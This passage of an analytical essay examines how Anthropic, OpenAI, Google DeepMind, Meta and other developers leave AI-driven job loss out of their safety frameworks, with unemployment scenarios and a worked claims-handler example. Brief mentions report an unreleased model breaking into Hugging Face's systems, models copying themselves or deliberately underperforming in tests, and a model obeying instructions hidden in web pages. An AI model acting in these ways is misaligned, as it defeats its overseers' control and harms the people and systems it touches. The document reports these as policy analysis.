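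Lichtenberg concludes that the data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original forecast. This slightly overstates the case. Amodei had written in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and most of the five years in his forecast were still to come. Low unemployment in 2026 counts against the earliest date in his range, but it's weak evidence about 2029.

McCrory and Amodei mainly disagree about the tasks that AI can't yet do. McCrory calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged". The government's database lists no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and people who know their field get better results from it and recover better from its mistakes. If McCrory is right, an experienced claims handler with Claude becomes more valuable. Amodei expects developers to close the gaps before she benefits for long. One way to settle this would be to track whether the number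 of remaining tasks shrinks from year to year, and whether employers pay more or less for people who can do them.

Amodei's public position has also moved. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill the working day and people become ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The statements can be reconciled, since in his farming story productivity rises for a long time before the collapse. But that makes his view hard to test, because he would expect good news about jobs before the bad news.

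### Three levels of unemployment

Anthropic published two policy proposals together in June. The Advanced AI Framework covers dangerous systems and would give government the authority to block their deployment, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Economic Policy Framework covers jobs. So Anthropic separated the two subjects in its advice to governments, as it did in its own risk reports, although it calls them "two sides of the same challenge".

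In the economic framework, Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for action because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and workers' share of national income.

Tier 1 is an economy with about 5% unemployment, close to the present rate, in which workers have to change jobs faster than many can manage. Anthropic's main proposal at this level is to give every American an investment account, which could include shares in AI companies. The accounts need years to grow, so the government would have to open them before any disruption was visible, and Anthropic concedes they wouldn't do much to help people who lose their jobs in the near term. Wage insurance would help sooner. If the claims handler took a job at two thirds of her old salary, the government would make up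 part of the difference for a limited time. US evidence is encouraging, but studies in Canada and Germany are less so. Anthropic also suggests tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles, easier licensing rules, training grants tied to particular employers, and better job matching.

At Tier 2, unemployment reaches about 10% and job searches stretch from months into years. Unemployment insurance would automatically last longer in every state, without Congress having to act. Anthropic also proposes targeted help for the worst-hit industries and monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out and for new graduates who have searched for work for some time without success. Including graduates matters if AI affects hiring first.

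At Tier 2, Anthropic would also back government rules and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. The wording refers to how fast firms roll out AI and replace workers, not how fast developers train stronger models. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Anthropic reasons similarly about the more ambitious safeguards in its scaling policy.

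However, Anthropic tests a model for dangerous knowledge of biology so that it can act before anyone gets hurt, whereas the 10% unemployment trigger would be reached only once nearly 10 million more Americans were out of work.

Tier 3 covers record unemployment alongside record output. Benefits would gradually move towards the same basic amount for everyone, since it becomes harder to justify basing them on a salary someone last earned years ago. The government would also need new revenue. The United States taxes wages more heavily than capital, so a shift of income from workers to owners would shrink the government's share of the economy just as the cost of supporting people rose. Anthropic lists options including higher capital gains taxes, a levy on AI use, a basic income and public funds that invest in AI, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

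The plan is therefore least specific about the most harmful scenarios. This is partly honesty, since nobody has run an economy under those conditions. But Anthropic also says it calibrated its recommendations to AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so it wasn't writing for the 50 million geniuses Amodei describes.

With the framework, Anthropic committed $200 million to research on which policies work and $150 million to fellowships for people early in their careers, who are supposed to help communities across the country benefit from AI. Neither programme would replace lost wages, and their combined funding is less than a thousandth of the roughly $485 billion a year that workers might lose in pay at 10% unemployment.

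### The September scenarios

In September, Anthropic published the model by Korinek and colleagues, who include McCrory. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for 2030.

The calculation starts with the share of work that AI could do and the share of that work for which people use it. In the extreme scenario, these are 50% and 60%, so AI is involved in 30% of all tasks in the economy. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks and does 90% of them without a person. It also creates no new tasks for people, whereas in the modest scenario one new task appears for every two that AI automates. Firms then need fewer knowledge workers, who here include managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. Workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly outside knowledge work. Unemployment depends on how many people have to change occupation and how quickly other occupations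 can absorb them.

For 2030, Korinek and colleagues obtain these results, with GDP and pay compared to an economy without AI:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in knowledge work | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other work | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
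| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact...* (2026) reports that in the extreme scenario nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. This is consistent with the table. Employment in knowledge work falls by 21.5%, and knowledge workers are about 62% of the workforce, so roughly 13% of all workers have to leave those jobs. Unemployment rises by only about 8 points because the rest find work in other occupations.

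An unemployment rate of 11.9% would be higher than any annual US rate since the Second World War, but only about half the 1933 rate. Anthropic's extreme scenario therefore lies between Tier 2 and Tier 3 of its own framework. It is also near the bottom of the range Amodei gave in 2025.

The extreme scenario also shows how the framework's main trigger, the unemployment rate, could fail. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages in knowledge work adjust fairly slowly. When they let wages adjust at once, knowledge workers' wages end up 42% lower than they would have been without AI, while overall unemployment is just 3.1%. A government that watched only unemployment would see a booming labour market even though millions of people had suffered a severe loss. Anthropic's advice to watch wages as well is therefore essential, but it hasn't set a wage level for any of its tiers.

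In the extreme scenario, the winners could compensate the losers, because the economy gains almost three times what knowledge workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore those workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR that such growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". But Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has ever made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

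Compensating workers would also take up much more of the economic gain if AI replaces people without being very productive. In one version of the model, AI automates 90% of the work it affects but raises GDP by only 7.2%, partly because the supply of capital is slow to expand. Compensating the knowledge workers would then use up 84% of the gain. Anyone who relies on growth to pay for compensation is therefore assuming that AI will be very productive.

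Some economists doubt that the extreme scenario is possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll thinks AI insiders are extrapolating from their own industry to the whole economy. He says several things would all have to go right, including unusually fast adoption and enough demand for everything AI produces. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the model for the company also saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible.

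Present data can't show which of the three scenarios the economy is following. All three start from the same mid-2026 readings and nearly all the divergence comes after 2027, so the healthy labour market McCrory describes is compatible with each. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, although other shocks might hide the early signs.

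### Between the model and the risk reports

Some possible harms involve both jobs and catastrophic risks. Korinek and colleagues, however, leave catastrophic risks out of their model, along with politics, recessions and financial crises, and Anthropic does not assess threats to jobs in its risk reports. Both omissions are defensible, because economists have no good way to fit an engineered pandemic into a model of wages, and bioweapons specialists have no special insight into unemployment.

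The most important case is very fast AI progress that also displaces workers. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, which is close to what the company monitors under automated R&D. Its risk reports might therefore give the first warning of the scenario, but the safeguards for that threat wouldn't help the displaced workers.

The economists include only a weak version of this self-improvement. In their model, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical work such as laboratory experiments still holds research back. They call this a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it might be too low. McCrory concedes that such upheaval is possible if AI automates innovation, but his team's model can't produce it.

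The model leaves out most of the harms with the best claim to be catastrophic. These include a deep slump, because knowledge workers who lose their salaries in the model don't cut their spending, so waiters and car dealers don't lose their jobs as a result. The model also misses much of the lasting damage to careers. It assumes that people who change occupation immediately earn the normal wage for the new one, whereas Korinek and colleagues cite research in which displaced workers who found new jobs took pay cuts of 10% to 20%. And since the model ends in 2030 and excludes advances in robotics, it can't show whether human work might lose its value for good.

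In his essay, Amodei connects automation to an underclass, concentrated wealth and the weakening of democracy. But he gives no threshold at which Anthropic would act and no estimate that an outside reviewer could check. Anthropic at least tries to provide these for other threats.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, and it now publishes an annual account of its progress. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five "pillars". The first is about solving the technical problems of AI safety. On the report's web page, Anthropic takes this to mean that developers can build and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The economy comes under the fourth and fifth pillars, on prosperity and on sharing AI's benefits.

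This division again treats severe harm as a technical matter and the economy as a matter of spreading gains. A permanent loss of the value of work would be severe and irreversible, yet it has no obvious place under a pillar about technical safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, describes time saved at work as a benefit. The World Health Organization's Africa office, for example, now uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. That saving is plainly good in an outbreak, but the same saving at an insurance company could benefit customers and harm claims staff.

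In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, with 64% of people sharing it. A common fear isn't necessarily a catastrophic risk, but the result gives Anthropic good reason to think that readers of its risk reports would be interested in job loss.

### Who can act

The best argument for covering job losses in policy papers rather than risk reports is that only governments can tax those who gain, pay benefits to millions of people and impose the same rules on every firm. If Anthropic refused to sell software that replaces claims handlers, insurers could buy it elsewhere. Anthropic writes that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response.

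Anthropic's own funding plans support this view. In October, it announced a fund that would start with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and grow with the company's value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives instability for workers as an example of what the fund might address, and says that "bolder approaches may be needed" than its earlier $200 million. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $50 billion, enough to replace only about a tenth of the pay lost in one year at 10% unemployment.

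Some governments have weaker tools than others, though. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection. If AI replaced call-centre workers in Manila, much of the profit might go to companies in California, where the Philippine government couldn't easily tax it. Clark's point that growth would bring new options applies mainly to countries that can tax that growth.

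Developers have information that governments lack. Through its Economic Index, Anthropic can see almost in real time which occupations use Claude and whether people delegate whole tasks to it. It also knows what its unreleased models can do, months before they could affect employment. In its economic framework, the company proposes that governments require AI developers, including Anthropic, to report how customers deploy their models and how this affects workers.

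Developers also influence the pace. They decide when to release a model, what to charge for it, and how much to invest in products that work alone rather than with a person. Dario Amodei thinks there is some room to steer customers towards doing more with the same staff, though he expects the market to produce plenty of cost-cutting anyway. Competition limits one company's influence but doesn't eliminate it. In July, when Anthropic announced the appointment of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Daniela Amodei said the company had a "dual responsibility" to understand AI's economic effects and to act on them.

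The argument that governments have the tools to respond is convincing about who should pay for the remedy, but much less so about who should assess the risk. Anthropic assesses how automated research might upset the balance of power between nations, even though no developer can restore it. A stronger reason for caution is that a developer has only some of the relevant data. Usage data can show that Claude now writes an insurer's letters, but not whether the people who used to write them have found other work. Anthropic could report what its models can do and how quickly customers are delegating work to them, and leave government statisticians to count jobs.

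Anthropic may find it harder to act on its findings once it sells shares to the public, which it planned to do in November. A decision to slow sales for the sake of workers would then cost outside investors money. Anthropic's legal form allows such a choice, but experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

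## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its work on jobs

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI puts figures on the worst harms in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". A rise in US unemployment to 10% would cost workers roughly $485 billion a year in pay, so mass job loss appears to meet the financial threshold. That depends on what counts as "economic damage", however, and severity is only one of OpenAI's five criteria.

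### The version in force

The definition comes from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still applying that version on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security, and nothing in it suggests that the next version of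 the framework will cover jobs.

OpenAI currently tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in either of the first two needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches it in self-improvement needs at least tighter security. At the Critical level, a model also needs safeguards during development. These rules can delay training and require extra computing power. After the break-in and the first evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

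OpenAI adds a danger to the list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI based these criteria partly on similar ones from Meta.

### Destroyed output, lost wages and transfers

Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 claims handlers $60,000 a year each, or $60 million in total. It replaces them with AI that costs $10 million a year, all of it spent on chips and electricity that other firms could have used. Six hundred of the handlers find new jobs that pay $40,000 a year, which equals the value of what they now produce. The other 400 find no work.

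The insurer still settles the same number of claims. The economy gains $24 million of new work from the 600 and uses up $10 million in chips and electricity, so total output rises by $14 million. The handlers, however, earn $36 million less than before, while the insurer saves $50 million, which its owners and customers share. If 10,000 employers did the same, the yearly figures would be these:

| | One insurer | 10,000 such employers |
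|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Workers' lost pay | $36 million | $360 billion |
| Gain to owners and customers | $50 million | $500 billion |
| Change in total output | +$14 million | +$140 billion |

The economic damage here is $360 billion if the term includes lost wages, which is well within OpenAI's range for severe harm, but zero if it means only destroyed output. Most of the change can also be seen as a transfer, because $360 billion of the $500 billion gain is income that workers used to receive and only the remaining $140 billion is new wealth.

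The result depends on how many people find work again. If none of the 1,000 handlers did, total output would fall by $10 million, because the economy would be using chips and electricity for work that idle people could do. A displacement that looks harmless in the national accounts after five years might therefore look harmful in the first year.

OpenAI's footnote on severe harm doesn't define economic damage. Economists usually separate losses that destroy something from losses to a cheaper competitor, because somebody else gains from the second kind. A new bakery that takes half the trade of the one across the road hasn't damaged the economy. On this view, the claims handlers' misfortune doesn't count as economic damage.

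But OpenAI can't leave out every transfer. If hackers used one of its models to steal $300 billion from bank accounts, the money would still exist in other hands, but OpenAI would surely still call the harm severe. Theft violates people's rights and ordinary competition doesn't, which is a good reason to treat them differently in law. But OpenAI defines severity by the size of the loss, and whether a loss violates someone's rights has little bearing on its size.

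The more natural reading is probably that losses to identifiable people count, even if others gain. Large-scale displacement would then meet the severity criterion. Even if only destroyed output counts, a deep slump could still meet it, because people who could be working produce nothing.

### A plausible harm, and perhaps a new one

The plausibility criterion requires that OpenAI be able to identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm. For jobs, there is a short path in which a model does a kind of office work more cheaply than people can, firms buy it, and other occupations don't expand fast enough to absorb the workers who are displaced. Korinek and colleagues quantify such a path in their extreme scenario. Some economists doubt that the scenario will happen, but the criterion doesn't require the harm to be likely.

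Nearly 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, also warned of job displacement in a public letter on AI's economic risks and opportunities, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI and the economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for his scepticism about AI, signed the letter.

It's harder to say whether the harm is "net new", OpenAI's term for an outcome that nobody could bring about with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI. Mass unemployment is clearly not new in that sense, since it happened during the Great Depression.

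However, OpenAI also considers the scale of an outcome, who could cause it and at what cost. Chemical weapons are more than a century old, but OpenAI tracks the danger that AI could help a novice make one. Job loss deserves the same treatment. In 2021 no insurer could have replaced its whole claims department for a sixth of the payroll. So job loss fails this criterion if it is described as "10% unemployment", but passes if it is described as "cheap replacement of millions of office workers within a few years". The second description is better because it is what people who worry about AI and jobs have in mind.

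### GDPval

OpenAI's measurability criterion calls for tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. The company already has a test of how well models do people's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A model's score is the percentage of tasks on which its work beats or ties with a professional's.

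Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o won or tied on 13.7% of tasks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. CoinGeek reported that when OpenAI announced the test in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47%, while GPT-5 scored 38.8%. In April 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI then switched to reporting results from a version of the test adapted by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which uses Elo ratings like those of chess players. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was rated about 1,748 and GPT-5.5 about 1,494. Sol would win roughly four out of five comparisons with GPT-5.5 by the usual chess formula. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, rated about 45 points lower than Sol and took about half as many steps per task. The benchmark tables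 in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, include no GDPval score.

One innocent explanation for the change is that the best models score near the test's maximum, so it no longer separates them well. But an Elo rating ranks models against each other and doesn't by itself show how often a model matches a professional, so the win-or-tie rate was more useful to anyone worried about displacement.

So far, GDPval does not seem to track the potential for job loss closely. The best score rose from 47% to 84.9% in seven months, yet McCrory still found no sign of AI in the unemployment figures in July 2026. One reason may be that GDPval covers separate pieces of work, while a claims handler, for example, also calls people back, chases missing documents and notices when a story has changed. OpenAI plans tests that include more of this back-and-forth, according to BusinessGhana.

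Tests for biological weapons capabilities, however, have much the same weakness. Years may pass without anyone attempting an attack, even if a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. OpenAI tracks the capability anyway because it could lead to harm. By that standard, GDPval is a reasonable start.

OpenAI presents the scores as good news for workers. Its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said in an interview quoted by BusinessGhana that people can use the models to offload some of their work and do "potentially higher value things". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) advertises a model that can "carry more of the work itself". These claims are compatible, but whether the claims handler moves on to more valuable work or loses her job depends on how much such work her employer has, which tests of the model cannot measure.

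### What people delegate

OpenAI's economic research is more relevant to labour market disruption. The company studied which users of Codex, its coding agent, had moved from asking a chatbot for help to handing over whole tasks. Windfall Trust reports that 98% of OpenAI's employees had used Codex in the previous month, compared with 17% of users at other organisations and 1% of individual users. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2% to 26% in six months.

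Early-career workers used Codex least. This could be because delegating well takes experience. It could also be an early sign of trouble for beginners, if senior staff now give agents the tasks they used to give junior colleagues. The study can't separate these explanations.

OpenAI's researchers think their colleagues' habits show what will happen elsewhere once firms reorganise their work. Windfall Trust is rightly sceptical, because OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product, get advice from the people who built it, and probably joined because they like AI. Its newsletter also criticises OpenAI for measuring usage mainly in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Agents use more tokens per request than chatbots do, so a rise in tokens doesn't mean that anyone has finished more work.

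None of these measurements can trigger a safeguard. Version 2 of the framework has no threshold for GDPval, which OpenAI published five months later. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on five in every six GDPval tasks, and OpenAI reported the figure in a launch announcement. By contrast, the company paused work when Astra appeared to be reaching a cybersecurity threshold.

### Can the harm be repaired?

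"Instantaneous or irremediable" is the hardest criterion for labour market disruption to meet. Under OpenAI's definition, a risk meets it if people would feel the severe harms as soon as the outcome occurs, or if the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them.

Although a claims handler who is laid off loses her salary at once, the severe harm from job losses, at hundreds of billions of dollars, would build up over months or years as thousands of firms made separate decisions. That makes it hard to describe as instantaneous, unlike the harm from an attack that shuts down a country's payment system overnight. Job loss therefore has to qualify as irremediable.

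The case against is strong. Lost money, unlike a lost life, can be replaced. In the example above, the government could take $36 million of the insurer's $50 million saving and give it to the displaced handlers, leaving them as well off as before and the owners and customers still $14 million ahead. A 72% tax on the saving might deter the insurer from automating, but a broader tax could raise the same money with less effect on any one decision. Retraining would lower the bill by getting more of the 400 back to work.

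Governments can also act before the effects are certain. Windfall Trust describes a study in which Karen Dynan and colleagues looked for policies the US wouldn't regret under any of four AI scenarios for its economy. They recommend public purchases of shares and a limited, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers displaced by foreign trade. Sam Altman also looked mainly to government for help in his 2023 Senate testimony.

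A possible remedy doesn't reduce the harm unless it is enacted. If Congress never passes the tax, the handlers are still $36 million a year poorer. A legislature controlled by people who gained from automation may see little reason to act. Even generous help can come too late to save a family's house.

A lot depends on whether "feasible" covers anything a competent government could do, or only what governments are likely to do in time. OpenAI seems to lean towards the second meaning when it discusses biology. It worries that a new pathogen could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards". Governments could, in principle, have stockpiled masks and built vaccine factories for this purpose, but OpenAI counts the safeguards that exist. It would be consistent to do the same for jobs.

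Existing safeguards for American workers have obvious gaps. Unemployment insurance, for instance, generally doesn't cover graduates who have never been hired. Help tied to the unemployment rate could also come late because, as Windfall Trust points out, many affected people would leave the workforce or settle for less work than they want.

But if a remedy counts only once it has been enacted, road deaths and child poverty are irremediable too, and the criterion excludes almost nothing. A more sensible test is how likely adequate help is to arrive before most of the damage is done. In a brief rise in unemployment, existing benefits would partly help. Whether help would arrive in time for a rapid slump in office work is uncertain, and depends as much on legislatures as on AI. If people permanently lost their economic power, they might also lose the political influence they would need to get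 a remedy.

OpenAI has applied the criterion generously before. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is "potentially irremediable". Like job loss, that harm wouldn't be instantaneous, and nobody has shown that it would be beyond repair. The two cases differ somewhat, because monthly statistics make job loss easier to track. Still, OpenAI could hardly object that the worst labour outcomes are only potentially irremediable.

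### The research list

OpenAI keeps a list of Research Categories for capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for full tracking. In 2025 the list contained nuclear and radiological weapons and four abilities that might help an AI system act alone or escape control, such as copying itself or deliberately underperforming in tests. For each item, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve its measurements and publish summaries where it can. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, receives the results and decides whether they justify a change in practice.

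This would suit job loss rather well. OpenAI has already done much of the measurement. It would have to write down how displacement could become severe and what evidence would change its assessment, but it wouldn't have to withhold any model.

The main objection is that research items are supposed to be candidates for full tracking, which would require OpenAI to minimise the risk sufficiently before release. As with Anthropic's thresholds, that could mean not selling the product at all. However, the framework's safeguards extend beyond technical controls. For the most dangerous biological capabilities, they include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Support for better unemployment insurance would be a natural equivalent, although it could only supplement other safeguards and would be much easier to promise than to achieve.

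OpenAI might justify leaving job disruption out of its Preparedness Framework on the same grounds it gave for removing persuasion in 2025. It said then that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks didn't fit the framework's criteria.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. None of the four covers employment. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. So OpenAI can assess a diffuse social harm with immature methods when it has a legal reason to.

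### Jobs in OpenAI's other documents

In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) separates safety from workforce issues, much as Anthropic does. The "Safety" heading covers frontier models and the protection of young people, while "Workforce and economic transition" appears with AI literacy and deepfakes under a heading about resilience in a changing world.

The system cards follow the same division. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models in the company's three tracked categories: High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch, and employment isn't one of them. One point does involve workplaces, since it covers how Astra behaves when it browses the web or works on a professional's computer,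 but the dangers it describes are that the model might delete data, make an unauthorised purchase or obey instructions hidden in a web page.

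## How Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers set their scope

Five other large developers also omit labour market disruption from their risk domains. Their policies are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and the frameworks of xAI (2026) and Amazon. Unlike OpenAI, none of the five puts a figure on severe harm.

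In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, except at Meta, which covers only chemical and biological ones.

| Developer | Risk domains | What counts as severe | Reason for leaving out other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | "Severe" harm, not defined further | Early research suggests that severe risks are most likely in these domains |
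| Meta | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Other processes handle harms that are gradual or partly remediable |
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Threats to national security or to public safety on a large scale | A broader programme handles risks below that level |
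| xAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Significant or severe harm, including to "society as a whole" | None; the list follows the EU's code of practice |
| Amazon | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Severe risks to public safety | The framework is for risks unique to frontier models that need special tests |

The table has no Chinese company. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared the industry's documents, Zhipu AI and MiniMax had promised to publish frameworks but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. DeepSeek later got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a scorecard of companies' safety practices.

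### Gradual harms

Meta explains most plainly why it leaves some risks out. Its test is nearly the same as OpenAI's, including the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms will fail this test because they "unfold gradually" or people can partly repair them. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to its other safety processes. Meta could agree that the loss of ten million office jobs would be a catastrophe and still keep it out of the framework. This is more candid than denying that job loss could be catastrophic, but it leaves open who at Meta would assess job loss.

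Meta doesn't strictly exclude gradual harms, though. Its list of catastrophic outcomes includes large-scale financial loss from scams in which AI picks the victims, wins their trust and moves the money. These losses build up over thousands of separate frauds, the money goes to someone else, and a bank can refund some of it. Much the same is true of lost wages. The main difference is that scammers break the law, so Meta can train a model to refuse to help them.

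Loss of control is another awkward case. Meta defines it as a situation in which humans can't feasibly regain the ability to direct or shut down AI systems, so it counts as irremediable. But Meta can't foresee what harm would follow, or when, and assumes that a catastrophe would come eventually. It therefore watches for failures in the testing before release and monitoring afterwards that keep AI under control.

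A similar method might work for job disruption. An assessor could ask whether benefit offices and retraining schemes would cope if a model with certain abilities went on sale next year, rather than forecast unemployment in 2032.

Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its list of risk domains even though it expects the harm to arrive at a "lower velocity" and thinks society could defend itself. It treats these as reasons to avoid very costly security measures. A developer could handle job loss the same way, by assessing the risk but applying only light safeguards.

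### The industry's shared argument

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out a common case for short lists of risks in June 2025. According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), frontier AI frameworks suit risks to public safety and national security that have four features: added danger compared with existing tools, severity and scale, a credible path to the harm, and speed or irreversibility. These features closely match Meta's criteria.

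The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large economic damage, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's hundreds of billions. That figure makes sense for a cyberattack, but applied to employment it would class normal turnover as a catastrophe. In the earlier example, an insurer displaced 1,000 claims handlers, who lost $36 million a year between them. About 560 such employers would bring the loss to $20 billion and displace 560,000 people, or roughly one American worker in 300. US employers lay off more people than that in an ordinary month.

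The requirement that a model add danger causes a different problem. The Forum describes an unresolved choice between measuring a model's risk against a fixed date and against whatever else is available now. It warns that the second approach can lead to "risk creep", in which each release looks harmless beside the previous one. Assessments of job loss would be very prone to this. If three companies sell equally good software for processing claims, each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own product wouldn't save any jobs, even if the three products together eliminate every job in the claims department.

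The Forum's best argument is that governments generally recognise the risks in these frameworks, sometimes in international law, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks. Microsoft, which cites the Forum's report, likewise leaves risks that depend heavily on local laws and norms to its wider governance programme. Almost every government has agreed to ban nerve agents, but governments disagree about how easily firms should be able to dismiss staff. A developer that set an acceptable level of displacement would be making employment policy for countries that had not asked it to.

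That is a good reason not to set a limit but a weaker reason not to measure anything, and Microsoft doesn't apply it consistently. In February 2026 the company added harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities, even though it acknowledged that the risks of persuasion often depend on where and how people use a model. It has no thresholds for manipulation yet and says it is still researching how to test for it.

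### Human labour as a yardstick

Google DeepMind and Amazon already use the replacement of workers to measure danger, but only the replacement of people who build AI. Google DeepMind has a threshold for a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Amazon's equivalent is a model capable of "replacing human researchers" and fully automating the development of dangerous models.

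Microsoft uses a broader measure. It rates a model as high-risk for "advanced autonomy" if the model can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days and correct itself when complex errors arise. A model also qualifies if it performs at expert level on the vast majority of coding tasks. Microsoft commits to lowering such a model's rating to medium or below before release. It describes a medium rating as the ability to do a few hours' worth of work, with human help when complex errors arise.

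Microsoft probably doesn't mean this literally, because it would then be unable to release a model of its own that could do a claims handler's work for a week, which is presumably what many customers want to buy. The safeguards it lists are for refusing harmful requests, monitoring abuse and preventing theft, and none of them would make a model worse at processing claims. But Microsoft would be collecting evidence directly relevant to displacement and using it only to protect people from other dangers.

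### Job loss as a structural risk

Google DeepMind's researchers have given a more principled reason for leaving jobs out. Their 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most mental work, into four groups. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Misalignment is when an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and a mistake is when it causes harm without realising. Structural risks come from interactions between many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault and correcting any one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm. The paper concentrates on technical work against misuse and misalignment.

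Displacement is mostly a structural risk. It involves no misuse, and the model does what its developer intends. If the model wrongly rejected thousands of claims, that would be a mistake, but claims handlers lose their jobs even if it decides every claim correctly. The damage to the labour market comes from many firms making the same sensible decision to automate, so changing any one firm's decision would prevent little of it.

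A technical safety programme would understandably exclude labour market disruption, because its engineers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests but have no comparable way to prevent job losses. If their work succeeds, it might even speed up those losses, since an insurer, for example, will give more of its claims work to a model that is honest, reliable and obedient.

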